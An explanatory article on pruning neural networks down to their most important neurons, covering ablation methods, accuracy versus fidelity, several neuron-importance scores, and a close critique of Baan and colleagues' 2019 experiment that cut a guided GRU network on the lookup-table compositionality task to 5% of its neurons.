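# Keeping only a neural network's most important neurons: how much behaviour survives and what it shows about internal structure

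## What does it mean to keep only a network's strongly connected neurons?

Neuron pruning means permanently removing neurons from a trained neural network. Researchers rank the neurons by estimated importance, keep the top share and delete the rest. One simple estimate is connection strength, the size of the weights that link a neuron to the layers on either side of it. Keeping only the strongly connected neurons means keeping those that rank highest by this measure. In *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019) kept only 5% of the neurons in a small network of a type then common in machine translation.

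Most people prune to make a network smaller and faster. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023, since updated) counts more than three thousand pruning papers from 2020 to 2024 and gives acceleration as the main goal. Others prune to find out which parts of a network produce its behaviour. Mozer and Smolensky (1988) already had both goals in mind in *Skeletonization*, and hoped that trimming the least relevant units would let them understand a network's behaviour "in terms of minimal 'rules'". A good score after pruning is enough for an engineer who wants a smaller, faster network, but much more evidence is needed to show that the surviving neurons were the ones producing the original network's behaviour.

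### What a neuron is, and what deleting one does

A neural network turns one list of numbers (the pixels of an image, say) into another (a score for each possible answer) through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation. It multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and biases through many small adjustments.

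For a network with one hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, write this as

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad y = W_2 h + b_2$$

where $x$ is the input, $h$ the list of hidden activations, $y$ the output and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function. Row $j$ of the matrix $W_1$ holds the weights going into hidden neuron $j$, and column $j$ of $W_2$ holds the weights coming out of it. So deleting neuron $j$ means deleting row $j$ of $W_1$, entry $j$ of $b_1$ and column $j$ of $W_2$. (Some authors store the matrices the other way round, which swaps "row" and "column" and changes nothing else.)

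A network with 3 inputs, 4 hidden neurons and 2 outputs has 26 parameters: 12 weights in $W_1$, 8 weights in $W_2$ and 6 biases. Deleting one hidden neuron removes its three incoming weights, its bias and its two outgoing weights, which leaves 20 parameters. The input and output sizes don't change, so the smaller network still fits wherever the larger one did.

This is convenient for transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer alternates attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which are small networks much like the one above. A neuron in a transformer is normally one hidden unit of an MLP block. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in each of five language models with roughly two to four billion parameters.

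### The procedure

Pruning to the strongest neurons takes four steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Give every neuron an importance score. This can be as simple as adding up the sizes of its weights, or it can require running the network on data.
3. Rank the neurons, keep the top share and delete the others.
4. Test what remains, either immediately or after retraining, which means training the surviving weights further.

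The test needs a measure of performance, such as loss or perplexity. Loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the right answers, and training works by reducing it. Perplexity, the usual measure for language models, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

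Retraining makes a large difference to the result. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) calls it critical because accuracy suffers significantly without it. When Berisha and colleagues removed 55% of the MLP neurons from an image classifier called DeiT-Base, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 57.6%. Ten further passes through the training data brought it back to 80.7%. The 57.6% figure shows what the surviving neurons could do without retraining, whereas the 80.7% figure also reflects what they learned afterwards, so it isn't a measurement of the original network.

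### Switching a neuron off without removing it

In ablation, a researcher switches a neuron off for a test and can switch it back on afterwards. Zero ablation sets neuron $j$'s activation, $h_j$, to zero for every input and leaves the weights unchanged. This produces exactly the same outputs as deleting the neuron, since it affects the next layer only through $h_j$ times its outgoing weights. However, the weight matrices keep their full size, so the network runs no faster. Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits*, use ablation to choose which neurons to delete. They zero one neuron, record the change in loss on a small batch of examples and restore the neuron. After many such trials, they permanently delete the neurons whose absence did the least harm.

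Mean ablation instead holds the activation at its average over some set of inputs, so the neuron still sends a constant signal, unlike a deleted neuron. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this method deletes the information that varies across inputs and preserves whatever is constant. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 3 and its two outgoing weights are 0.5 and −1. Mean ablation then adds 1.5 to one output and −3 to the other, whatever the input. Deleting the neuron and adding those constants to the next layer's bias gives the same result. Berisha and colleagues do this, so their 57.6% is the accuracy after deletion with the bias correction, and plain deletion may give a different figure.

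How much it matters whether a unit's activation is replaced with zero or with its average depends on the network. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated selected units in several language models both ways. In most of the models, whose average activations were close to zero, the two methods produced almost perfectly correlated drops in performance (0.988 to 0.999). The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model whose average activations are often well away from zero.

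Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can hurt performance. It can delete information about the input, and the replacement value can mislead the later layers, for instance by producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training. They call the second effect "spoofing". To reduce it, they searched for the constant that did the least damage on a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as setting the activation to zero and 33.0% as much as using its mean. Their components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the percentages may not carry over to single neurons. But deleting a neuron has the same effect as setting its activation to zero, so a drop in score right after pruning may partly reflect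 spoofing as well as the loss of what the deleted neurons contributed.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in image networks, setting neurons to zero does significantly less damage than setting them to their mean, so the mean is not always the less damaging choice.

### Weight pruning and knowledge distillation

Neuron pruning is easy to confuse with weight pruning, which removes individual connections anywhere in the network. Weight pruning leaves zeros scattered through the network's matrices but doesn't change their size. Neuron pruning, as *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) points out, deletes whole rows or columns and leaves smaller matrices with no gaps. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Network* reports that weight pruning cut the image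 network AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. That figure doesn't show how many neurons AlexNet needs, because a neuron can lose nine tenths of its connections and remain in the network.

Knowledge distillation trains a separate network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard form, in which the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer, and often learns from the correct labels too. Because the student has its own weights and keeps no part of the teacher, its success can't show which of the teacher's neurons mattered.

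The literature uses the terms "distillation" and "pruning" somewhat loosely. Baan and colleagues write of "distilling the network" when they delete its weakly connected neurons, but this is pruning, since they trained no student network. The two techniques can also be combined. Berisha and colleagues retrained their pruned networks with the unpruned original as teacher.

### Three standards of success

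Suppose a network answers ten questions and gets eight right, missing questions 3 and 7. A pruned version also gets eight right, but misses 5 and 9.

| Network | Questions missed | Score | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 7 | 8 of 10 | – |
| Pruned version A | 5, 9 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Pruned version B | 3, 7 (same wrong answers) | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Both pruned versions match the original's accuracy, but only version B meets the standard of fidelity, which is how closely the reduced network's outputs match the original's, mistakes included. Version A's fidelity is as low as it could be, because two networks that each get eight answers out of ten right must share at least six right answers. Stanton and colleagues warn that accuracy alone can produce high agreement. Two independently trained networks with accuracies of 75% and 95% will agree on at least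 70% of cases. An agreement rate therefore means little without a baseline, such as the agreement between the original and an unrelated network of similar accuracy.

Version A is realistic. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with compressed copies, mostly made by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2%, while as many as 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They saw the same pattern with Wanda, a weight-pruning method: as they removed more weights, accuracy barely changed and flips rose steadily. They explain that the flips nearly cancel out because a model's wrong answers tend to be close calls, so a small disturbance changes them more often, and some of them become correct. In one 70-billion-parameter model, compression changed 5.0%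 of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones.

Definitions of a flip vary. Dutta and colleagues don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counts every position in a text where the model's top choice of next token changes, right or wrong. One can also compare the full probabilities using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two models give each token. Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, Felicio found a median of 1.05 flips per unit of total variation, so a total variation of 0.10 usually means about a tenth of the top choices have changed.

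Fidelity on one kind of test doesn't guarantee it on another. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used questions that a language model could answer both in its own words and as multiple choice. After pruning, the model often failed to produce the answer but still picked it from the list. High fidelity is also not always desirable, because a pruned network that scores better than the original must behave differently from it on some inputs.

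The most demanding standard is that the reduced network reaches its answers by the same internal computation as the full network. Matching outputs can't establish this. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six designs sort the list and check the result, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. They generated 100 variants of each design. All 600 networks scored at least 96%, so any two must agree on at least 92% of the test cases, whether they sort or count. The difference showed up only when Sun and Toneva compared the networks' internal activations. On their similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sorting designs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting designs.

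Checking that the relevant parts are still present isn't enough either. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied the same name-completion task in GPT-2, which earlier research had traced to 26 attention heads (the separate units of an attention block). They removed the 30% of MLP neurons with the weakest incoming connections and did not retrain. All 26 heads were intact, but the ones that normally copy the right name into the answer now attended mostly to the wrong one, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. Perplexity was a poor guide to this failure. It worsened from 11.5 to 74.6, but a version that had lost 30% of its attention heads at random reached 140.1 and still chose the right name twice as often.

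## What happened when a trained network was cut to 5% of its neurons?

Baan and colleagues published their experiment in August 2019 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks for language. Hupkes (2020), one of the two supervisors, recounts in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* that it came out of a June project with seven master's students. Pruning was a small part of the work, which mostly compared two kinds of network that had the same architecture but solved the same task differently. The better kind seemed to rely on a few strongly connected neurons, and the pruning tested whether those neurons could do the task alone.

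### The lookup-table task

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, designed the task to test whether a network can combine things it has learned separately. A lookup table maps each of the eight three-bit strings (000 to 111) to one of those eight strings, and no two inputs share an output. The network has to memorise eight tables, t1 to t8, chosen at random from the 40,320 possible ones, and also apply two of them in a row.

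In an example from Baan and colleagues, t1 turns 001 into 010, and t2 turns 010 into 110. Given the input "001 t1 t2", the network should output "001 010 110", the starting string followed by the result of each step. An answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence is right. Picking each string at random from the eight possibilities would succeed about 0.2% of the time (one in 8 × 8 × 8).

Looking up a single table requires only memorisation. The hard part is learning that "t1 t2" means "apply t1, then t2". A network that has learned this can handle pairs of tables that never appeared together in training, which a network that has memorised each pair as a unit can't do. Researchers call the first kind of solution compositional, although Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, attribute part of the controversy over compositional networks to a lack of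 agreement about what the word means. In practice, a compositional solution to the lookup tables is one that scores highly on combinations absent from training.

Ordinary training rarely produces such a solution. Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 networks on input-output examples, holding back two of the eight input strings for every pair of tables. Most networks learned the training examples. They averaged 19.6% accuracy on the held-back ones, and only 0.75% of the networks scored above 90%.

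Baan and colleagues used several test sets of increasing difficulty. All the pruning results come from the hardest, called "new compositions". In training, the network saw tables t7 and t8 only on their own, and in this test it has to combine them with each other. The two tables make four ordered pairs, since each can also follow itself, and each pair has eight possible inputs, so the test has only 32 questions.

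### The network and attentive guidance

The network is an encoder-decoder with 512 neurons in each part. The encoder processes the input one token at a time, and the decoder produces the output one token at a time. Both are recurrent, so the activations at one step feed back into the same layer at the next.

The neurons are gated recurrent units (GRUs). Leaving out the biases, Baan and colleagues give their equations as

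$$z_t = \sigma(W_{hz}h_{t-1} + W_{iz}x_t), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_{hr}h_{t-1} + W_{ir}x_t)$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W_{hh}(r_t \circ h_{t-1}) + W_{ih}x_t\big), \qquad h_t = z_t \circ \tilde h_t + (1 - z_t)\circ h_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $h_t$ is the list of activations after step $t$, $\circ$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each neuron has two gates. A neuron keeps its old activation when its update gate $z_t$ is near 0 and takes the new candidate value $\tilde h_t$ when the gate is near 1. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the neuron's previous activation goes into computing the candidates.

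The decoder also uses attention. Before producing each output token, it gives every input token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and receives the weighted average of the encoder's activations.

Hupkes, Korrel and colleagues (2018), in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, found that they could get compositional solutions by supervising these weights during training. Their method, attentive guidance, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. In the form that Baan and colleagues used, the penalty is

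$$\mathcal{L}_{AG} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i,t} a_{i,t}\log \hat a_{i,t}$$

The sum runs over every input token $i$ and each of the $T$ output steps $t$. Here $\hat a_{i,t}$ is the network's attention to token $i$ at step $t$, and the target $a_{i,t}$ is 1 for the token that matters at that step and 0 for the rest. For "001 t1 t2", that token is 001 at the first step, t1 at the second and t2 at the third. The penalty is therefore the average, over the steps, of $-\log$ of the attention on that token. If the three tokens get 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 of the attention at their steps, the terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0, and the penalty is about 0.31.

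Guidance stops when training ends. At test time, a guided network and an unguided baseline have the same architecture and receive the same input, so they can differ only in their learned weights.

Baan and colleagues trained five networks of each kind. Their sequence accuracies on two of the test sets were as follows. ("Held-out compositions" are pairs missing from training whose tables the network has met in other pairs.)

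| Run | Guided, held-out compositions | Guided, new compositions | Baseline, held-out compositions | Baseline, new compositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The guided networks clearly do something that the baselines don't, but their solution has limits. Hupkes and colleagues found that when a guided network had to apply more than two tables in a row, its accuracy fell rapidly and its attention became diffuse. When they supplied the correct attention at every step, performance was almost always perfect, even on very long sequences.

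### Finding the functional groups

Baan and colleagues drew diagrams of roughly the strongest 1% of connections in some of the weight matrices to see where the two kinds of network differed inside. The baselines' strong connections looked cluttered, with no obvious centres. In the guided networks, a few neurons had many strong connections, often nearly all positive or nearly all negative.

They suspected that these neurons had specialised jobs. To check, they trained a linear classifier to predict, from the encoder's 512 activations, which table the encoder had just received. The classifier gives each neuron a weight for each possible answer, and the size of the weight indicates how heavily it relies on that neuron. They added neurons to a set one at a time, starting with the largest weights, until the set reached 95% of the accuracy the classifier had with all 512. They called this set a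 functional group.

The ranking comes from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), which used it to look for neurons that carry grammatical information in translation and language models. Dalvi and colleagues trained their classifier with a penalty that favours small sets of neurons. Baan and colleagues left out the penalty to compare how widely the two kinds of network spread the same information.

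| What the classifier predicts | From which activations | Accuracy with all units (baseline / guided) | Group size, baseline | Group size, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current table | Encoder neurons | 0.98 / 1.00 | 35 | 2 |
| Position in the input | Encoder neurons | 0.98 / 1.00 | 40 | 2 |
| Current table | Decoder update gates | 0.53 / 1.00 | 52 | 22.2 |
| Current table | Decoder reset gates | 0.52 / 1.00 | 44 | 20.8 |

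Two neurons are enough to identify the current table in a guided encoder, compared with 35 in a baseline. The baseline's encoder holds the table's identity almost perfectly, as expected, since it has just received the table. But a classifier can recover the identity from the gates that control the baseline's decoder only about half the time, whereas in the guided networks it always can. This suggests that the guided decoder handles each table as a separate step.

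The contrast between 2 and 35 neurons is hard to interpret, because the baselines in the lookup-table experiment may be less disorganised than the count of 35 implies. A network can store a piece of information compactly as a particular combination of many neurons, and counting neurons then makes it look scattered. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports an example in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In networks with one type of activation function, 74% of the neurons specialised in one or other of two unrelated tasks. Networks that used tanh, as GRUs do, showed no such division between individual neurons, but the researchers found a clear separation when they looked at combinations of neurons.

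What a classifier can read from a neuron can also differ from what the network uses the neuron for. Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify parts of speech from the neurons of an English translation model, and it reached 93.5% accuracy with access to all of them. When they retrained it on only the top-ranked 10%, it reached 89.1%, but the bottom-ranked 10% still gave 80.6%, so much of the information was also available outside the top neurons. They then switched off neurons in the translation model itself. Removing those ranked highest for parts of speech damaged translation less than removing neurons chosen because similar ones existed in independently trained copies of the model.

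Baan and colleagues report no test in which they switched off the two-neuron groups. Their evidence that these neurons matter is the strength of the neurons' connections. On average, 93% of the neurons in the guided networks' functional groups were among the 5% with the strongest weights, compared with about 5% expected for randomly chosen neurons. If the figure refers to the groups for the current table, as its place in their text suggests, it rests on about ten neurons (two in each of five networks). Even so, fewer than one of the ten would be expected in the top 5% by chance, so the association is hard to dismiss.

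However, most strongly connected neurons don't belong to a group, even though nearly all the group neurons are strongly connected. The top 5% of an encoder is 26 neurons. About four of them belong to the groups for the current table and the position in the input, and the activations of the other 22 or so have no identified role.

### The pruning

Baan and colleagues then took the trained guided networks and kept only the 5% of neurons with the largest weights in the encoder and in the decoder, which left 26 neurons in each.

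Keeping 5% of the neurons keeps only about 0.26% of the recurrent weights, because a recurrent weight survives only if the neurons at both of its ends survive. Each recurrent matrix shrinks from 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights to 26 × 26 = 676. The encoder has three of these matrices (one for each gate and one for the candidate activation), so its recurrent weights fall from 786,432 to 2,028. Its input matrices keep about 5% of their weights, because all 16 numbers that represent each input token remain.

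The networks averaged 12.4% on new compositions immediately after pruning, and 92.5% after retraining for 20 passes through the training data. Baan and colleagues compare this with 82.3% for the full networks and conclude that most of a guided network's neurons "do not contribute to a compositional solution at all".

The paper doesn't specify how a neuron's weights were combined into a single strength, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess. The choice isn't obvious for a GRU neuron, because its incoming weights are rows in six matrices, its outgoing recurrent weights are columns in three of those, and it also connects to the attention mechanism or the output layer. The top 26 neurons could change depending on whether the weights' absolute values are summed or only the largest is used, and on which matrices are counted.

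### Was the pruned network really better?

The improvement from 82.3% to 92.5% is probably smaller than it looks, because the two figures seem to average different numbers of networks. The 82.3% is the average of the first three guided runs in the table above (0.69, 0.97 and 0.81), while all five average 87%. It most likely comes from another experiment by Baan and colleagues, which used three networks and lists the intact guided network at 0.82. The 92.5% can't be the average of three 32-question tests, since the nearest possible values are 91.7% and 92.7%. It is exactly 148 out of 160, which suggests it covers all five networks. If so, the fair comparison is 87% against 92.5%, an average gain of fewer than two questions out of 32 per network. The five full networks differ from each other by as many as nine questions.

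Extra training alone could explain a gain of that size. Hupkes and colleagues noticed that guided networks keep improving on held-out examples long after they have fitted the training data. Training the unpruned networks for the same 20 additional epochs would have shown whether it did, but Baan and colleagues report no such comparison.

The other experiment hints at the same explanation. Baan and colleagues put a component from a baseline network into a guided network, froze it and retrained everything else with guidance. Accuracy on new compositions fell from 0.82 to 0.17 with a baseline's whole encoder and to 0.12 with a baseline's whole decoder. But it rose to 0.91 with the baseline's candidate-activation recurrent weights ($W_{hh}$) in the decoder, and to 0.89 with the corresponding input weights ($W_{ih}$) in the encoder. These last two networks kept all their neurons and improved about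 as much as the pruned ones did. The researchers suggest that the frozen part may act as a kind of regularisation, or that the attention penalty may give some components a poor training signal.

### What were the removed neurons doing?

Of the three figures, only the 12.4% describes the surviving neurons as the original training left them. It amounts to about four correct answers out of 32, where a baseline network gets less than one. The strongly connected neurons therefore retain some of the guided solution, but not most of it, so the other 95% must have contributed to the original network's answers. Some of that contribution may have been only a steady signal that the surviving neurons had come to depend on. Deletion removes this signal, whereas mean ablation would have preserved it.

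Baan and colleagues accept that some of the function was distributed among the weakly connected neurons, but argue that these neurons "do not play a crucial role" because the others could take over after retraining. This is reasonable evidence that a network can learn to work without them, but it doesn't show that they did nothing in the original network.

The retraining used the original training settings, which for a guided network would include the attention penalty. So as the remaining neurons adjusted, the network again received the signal that had produced the compositional solution. The component swaps suggest how much this signal matters. When Baan and colleagues put the whole encoder of a guided network into a baseline and retrained the rest without guidance, accuracy on new compositions was 0.02, even though all 512 of the encoder's neurons kept their weights. The comparison isn't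 exact, because the decoder in that test came from a baseline. Retraining a pruned guided network without the penalty would show how much of the recovery came from the surviving neurons.

A more basic omission is a random-pruning control. If strongly connected neurons are special, 26 randomly chosen neurons should do worse, both before and after retraining, but Baan and colleagues report neither result. Other networks often recover surprisingly well from random pruning, as a later section describes. There is reason to expect the same here, because the task is tiny. It has 512 possible questions with two tables and 64 with one, while even the pruned encoder has 2,028 recurrent weights, so almost any 26 neurons might be enough to relearn it.

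They also did not report pruning a baseline network. If a baseline cut to 26 neurons also returned to its original accuracy after retraining, then the ability to survive pruning would not depend on having a compositional solution. The comparison would need an easier test set, because a baseline's accuracy on new compositions is already so low that pruning could barely reduce it. Finally, they measured only the pruned networks' accuracy, not their fidelity to the originals, so it is unknown whether the retrained networks miss the same questions as the originals.

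Even a perfect score would not show how the network computes its answers. Hupkes gives an example from her own work, in which recurrent networks learned to evaluate spelled-out arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. They got the answers right by using a shortcut, keeping a running total and counting minus signs, rather than working through the brackets recursively as one might have assumed.

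### Why could small networks not learn the task?

Baan and colleagues end by asking why smaller networks had failed to learn the task from scratch if 26 neurons in the encoder and 26 in the decoder can solve it.

This slightly overstates the earlier result. Hupkes and colleagues trained networks with 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons per layer, so none was as small as 26. The unguided networks failed at every size, never exceeding 30% across the held-out data. The guided ones needed a certain size to generalise well, but even the smallest did better than the largest unguided ones.

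A small recurrent layer can hold a solution. Liška and colleagues designed one by hand with 29 neurons. Eight indicated the current table, eight the next table, six the input string, three the position in the output and four the bits produced so far. They trained a recurrent layer to follow this code by giving it the correct activations at every step, then froze it and trained the output layers on single tables only. The finished network answered 96% of all questions correctly, including those on pairs of tables. It had an extra layer of ten neurons and a slightly different input format, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, the result shows that the difficulty is in finding a small solution by training, and that a strong enough training signal can overcome it.

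Hupkes's thesis repeats the pruning figures without adding controls, and suggests an explanation based on the lottery-ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains many possible small ones, a few of which start with weights from which training succeeds. A network that starts small has far fewer chances of containing one of these. A finding by Liška and colleagues on the same task doesn't fit this explanation well. They took one of their most successful sets of starting weights and trained it again 1,000 times, with the examples in different random orders, and it was no more likely to succeed than one of the least successful sets. Those networks were unguided and none was pruned, so the lottery-ticket explanation could still hold for the guided ones. A simpler possible explanation is that the pruned networks started their 20 epochs from weights that already partly worked, whereas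 the small networks had to learn everything from scratch.

No one seems to have replicated the pruning experiment. Researchers who later worked on the lookup tables mostly looked for architectures that generalise without guidance. *Transcoding compositionally* (2019) changed how the network uses attention, and Baan and colleagues cite it as reaching similar solutions without that extra supervision. *The Neural Data Router* (2021) found that standard transformers fail to generalise on the task and that modified ones do better.

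*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) is the closest recent experiment, though it uses different tasks. It trained small networks to apply several rules, for instance to binary sequences, and used importance scores to extract a subnetwork for each rule. The subnetworks kept more of their accuracy on their own rule than on the others, and two ways of scoring importance gave consistent results. Testing each subnetwork on the other rules can show that the selected parts are specific to one function and not just generally useful, a comparison the 2019 experiment lacked.

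## How is a neuron's importance scored, and when does connection strength mislead?

Baan and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their weights. This kind of importance score is the easiest to compute because it requires only the network, with no data to run through it. Other scores use the neuron's activations, the loss or the neuron's position in the wider network, and they often lead to different choices of which neurons to keep.

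A neuron with large incoming weights can contribute less to the output than one with small incoming weights. Suppose two neurons use ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero), have a bias of zero, and receive the input (1, 1). Neuron A has incoming weights of 3 and 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. Its activation is 6, so it adds 0.6 to the output. Neuron B has incoming weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2. Its activation is 1, so it adds 2. The output is 2.6, and most of it comes from B.

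### Connection strength

Curci, Mocanu and Pechenizkiyi (2021), in *Truly Sparse Neural Networks at Scale*, borrow a measure called node strength from graph theory. The importance of neuron $j$ is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights:

$$I_j = \sum_i |w_{ij}|$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ in the previous layer. A scores 6 and B scores 1. A network that kept only the stronger neuron would keep A, and its output would fall from 2.6 to 0.6. Keeping B would have left 2.0.

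Curci and colleagues argue that the score identifies a network's hubs, and they used it to delete neurons during training. On a particle-physics dataset, their network went from about 50,000 connections to 10,000. Its accuracy was 73.50%, compared with 73.59% for the same kind of network without the deletions. On images of clothing, accuracy fell from 90.48% to 89.43%. The remaining weights kept training after each deletion, so these results, like those of the 2019 experiment, don't show that the deleted neurons had contributed nothing.

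The formula ranks A and B in the wrong order because it leaves out the outgoing weights. Adding them to the sum would still put A ahead, with 6.1 to B's 3, but multiplying by them corrects the order. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) measures a neuron's magnitude as the length of its vector of incoming weights times its outgoing weight, which gives 0.42 for A and 1.41 for B. This measure uses no data, so it can't account for the inputs the network receives. If the two inputs were always equal and opposite, such as (1, −1), both neurons would output zero however large their weights were.

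### Weight times activation

A large weight matters little if the signal passing through it is weak. Dekhovich, Sluiter and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Relief*, therefore run the network on a sample of data and score each connection by its share of what the receiving neuron gets:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\overline{|w_{ij}x_i|}}{\sum_k \overline{|w_{kj}x_k|} + |b_j|}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of the sending neuron, $b_j$ is the receiving neuron's bias, and the bar means an average over the sample. In the example, A supplies 0.6 of the 2.6 that reaches the output, or 23%, and B supplies 77%.

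This method scores individual connections rather than whole neurons. For each receiving neuron, Dekhovich and colleagues keep connections in order of their share, largest first, until the shares add up to a preset total, such as 95%, and delete the rest. Using samples of 1,000 images and retraining after each round, they cut an image classifier to 1.92% of its weights and lost 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

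The score is local, so a connection that supplies 77% of a neuron's input gets the same score whether that neuron is vital to the network or has no effect on it. The score also counts constant signals, although a change to the next neuron's bias could replace them.

Berisha and colleagues avoid the second problem by ranking neurons by the variance of their activations, so a constant neuron scores zero. But variance, like incoming strength, leaves out the outgoing weights. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, multiplies the two together and scores neuron $j$ as

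$$\mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert^2$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert^2$ is the sum of its squared outgoing weights. When the outputs depend linearly on the neuron, this is the average squared change in the outputs after mean ablation.

### The change in loss

A more direct approach is to remove the neuron and measure the damage. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, define importance as the squared change in the loss $E$:

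$$I_m = \big(E - E_{\text{without } m}\big)^2$$

Computing this exactly requires a separate test for every neuron, and a language model can have hundreds of thousands of them. Molchanov and colleagues estimate it from a gradient instead. Imagine multiplying the neuron's output by a number $z_m$ that is normally 1, so that setting it to 0 removes the neuron. The gradient $\partial E/\partial z_m$ gives the slope of the loss at $z_m = 1$, and following that slope down to 0 predicts the effect of removal:

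$$I_m \approx \left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_m}\right)^2 = \Big(\sum_s g_s w_s\Big)^2$$

The sum runs over the neuron's incoming weights and bias, and $g_s$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_s$. Ordinary training already computes these gradients for all neurons at once.

Suppose the correct output in the example is 3 and the loss is the squared error, so the loss starts at 0.16. Removing A raises it by 0.84 and removing B raises it by 5.60. Their true importances are the squares of these increases, 0.71 and 31.4. The gradient estimates, 0.23 and 2.56, rank the neurons correctly but are much too small because they treat the loss as a straight line when it curves upwards. A second version of the method includes the curvature and gives the exact answer here. If the correct output is 2.6, the slope is zero and the straight-line estimate scores both neurons at zero, although removing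 B would still raise the loss considerably. Averaging the squared gradients over many batches of data makes this less likely.

How well the size of a neuron's weights indicates its importance varies widely between networks. Molchanov and colleagues compared the scores with the measured effect of removing filters, the convolutional counterpart of neurons, from large image classifiers. In ResNet-101, the rank correlation with the measured effect was 0.965 for the gradient estimate and 0.587 for weight magnitude. In DenseNet-201, the figures were 0.932 and 0.300. In ResNet-18, however, weight magnitude reached a correlation of 0.861. In LeNet3, a much smaller network that they pruned without retraining, removing the filters with the smallest weights did as much damage as removing filters at random.

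Batch normalisation may be part of the reason. Many image networks use it to rescale each filter's output to a standard spread, so multiplying the filter's incoming weights by ten doesn't change what later layers receive. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this among the ways to change a network's weights without changing what it computes. Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, since LeNet3 doesn't use it.

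Squaring the change in loss discards its sign, so the score measures how much a neuron affects the loss, whether it helps or hurts. Molchanov and colleagues point out that removing some neurons lowers the loss, and their formula ranks these harmful neurons as highly as neurons that help by the same amount. Researchers who trace circuits use refinements of the gradient estimate, including integrated gradients and RelP, which a later section describes.

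### Importance passed back from the output

Yu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *NISP*, start from the other end of the network. They rank the neurons in the last layer before classification by how useful they are for telling the classes apart, then pass the scores backwards one layer at a time:

$$s_i = \sum_j |w_{ij}|\, s_j$$

A neuron is important if it has strong connections to important neurons. This definition corrects the main weakness of a purely local score, because a strong connection to a useless neuron no longer raises the score.

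Yu and colleagues derive the formula from a worst-case argument. They want to delete the neurons whose removal changes the last layer least. Common activation functions can enlarge a change only by a limited factor, so the change that reaches the last layer is at most a constant times the deleted activations, multiplied by the absolute weights along every path. They then replace the size of each neuron's activations with a single upper limit for all neurons, so the formula depends only on the weights and the ranking of the last layer.

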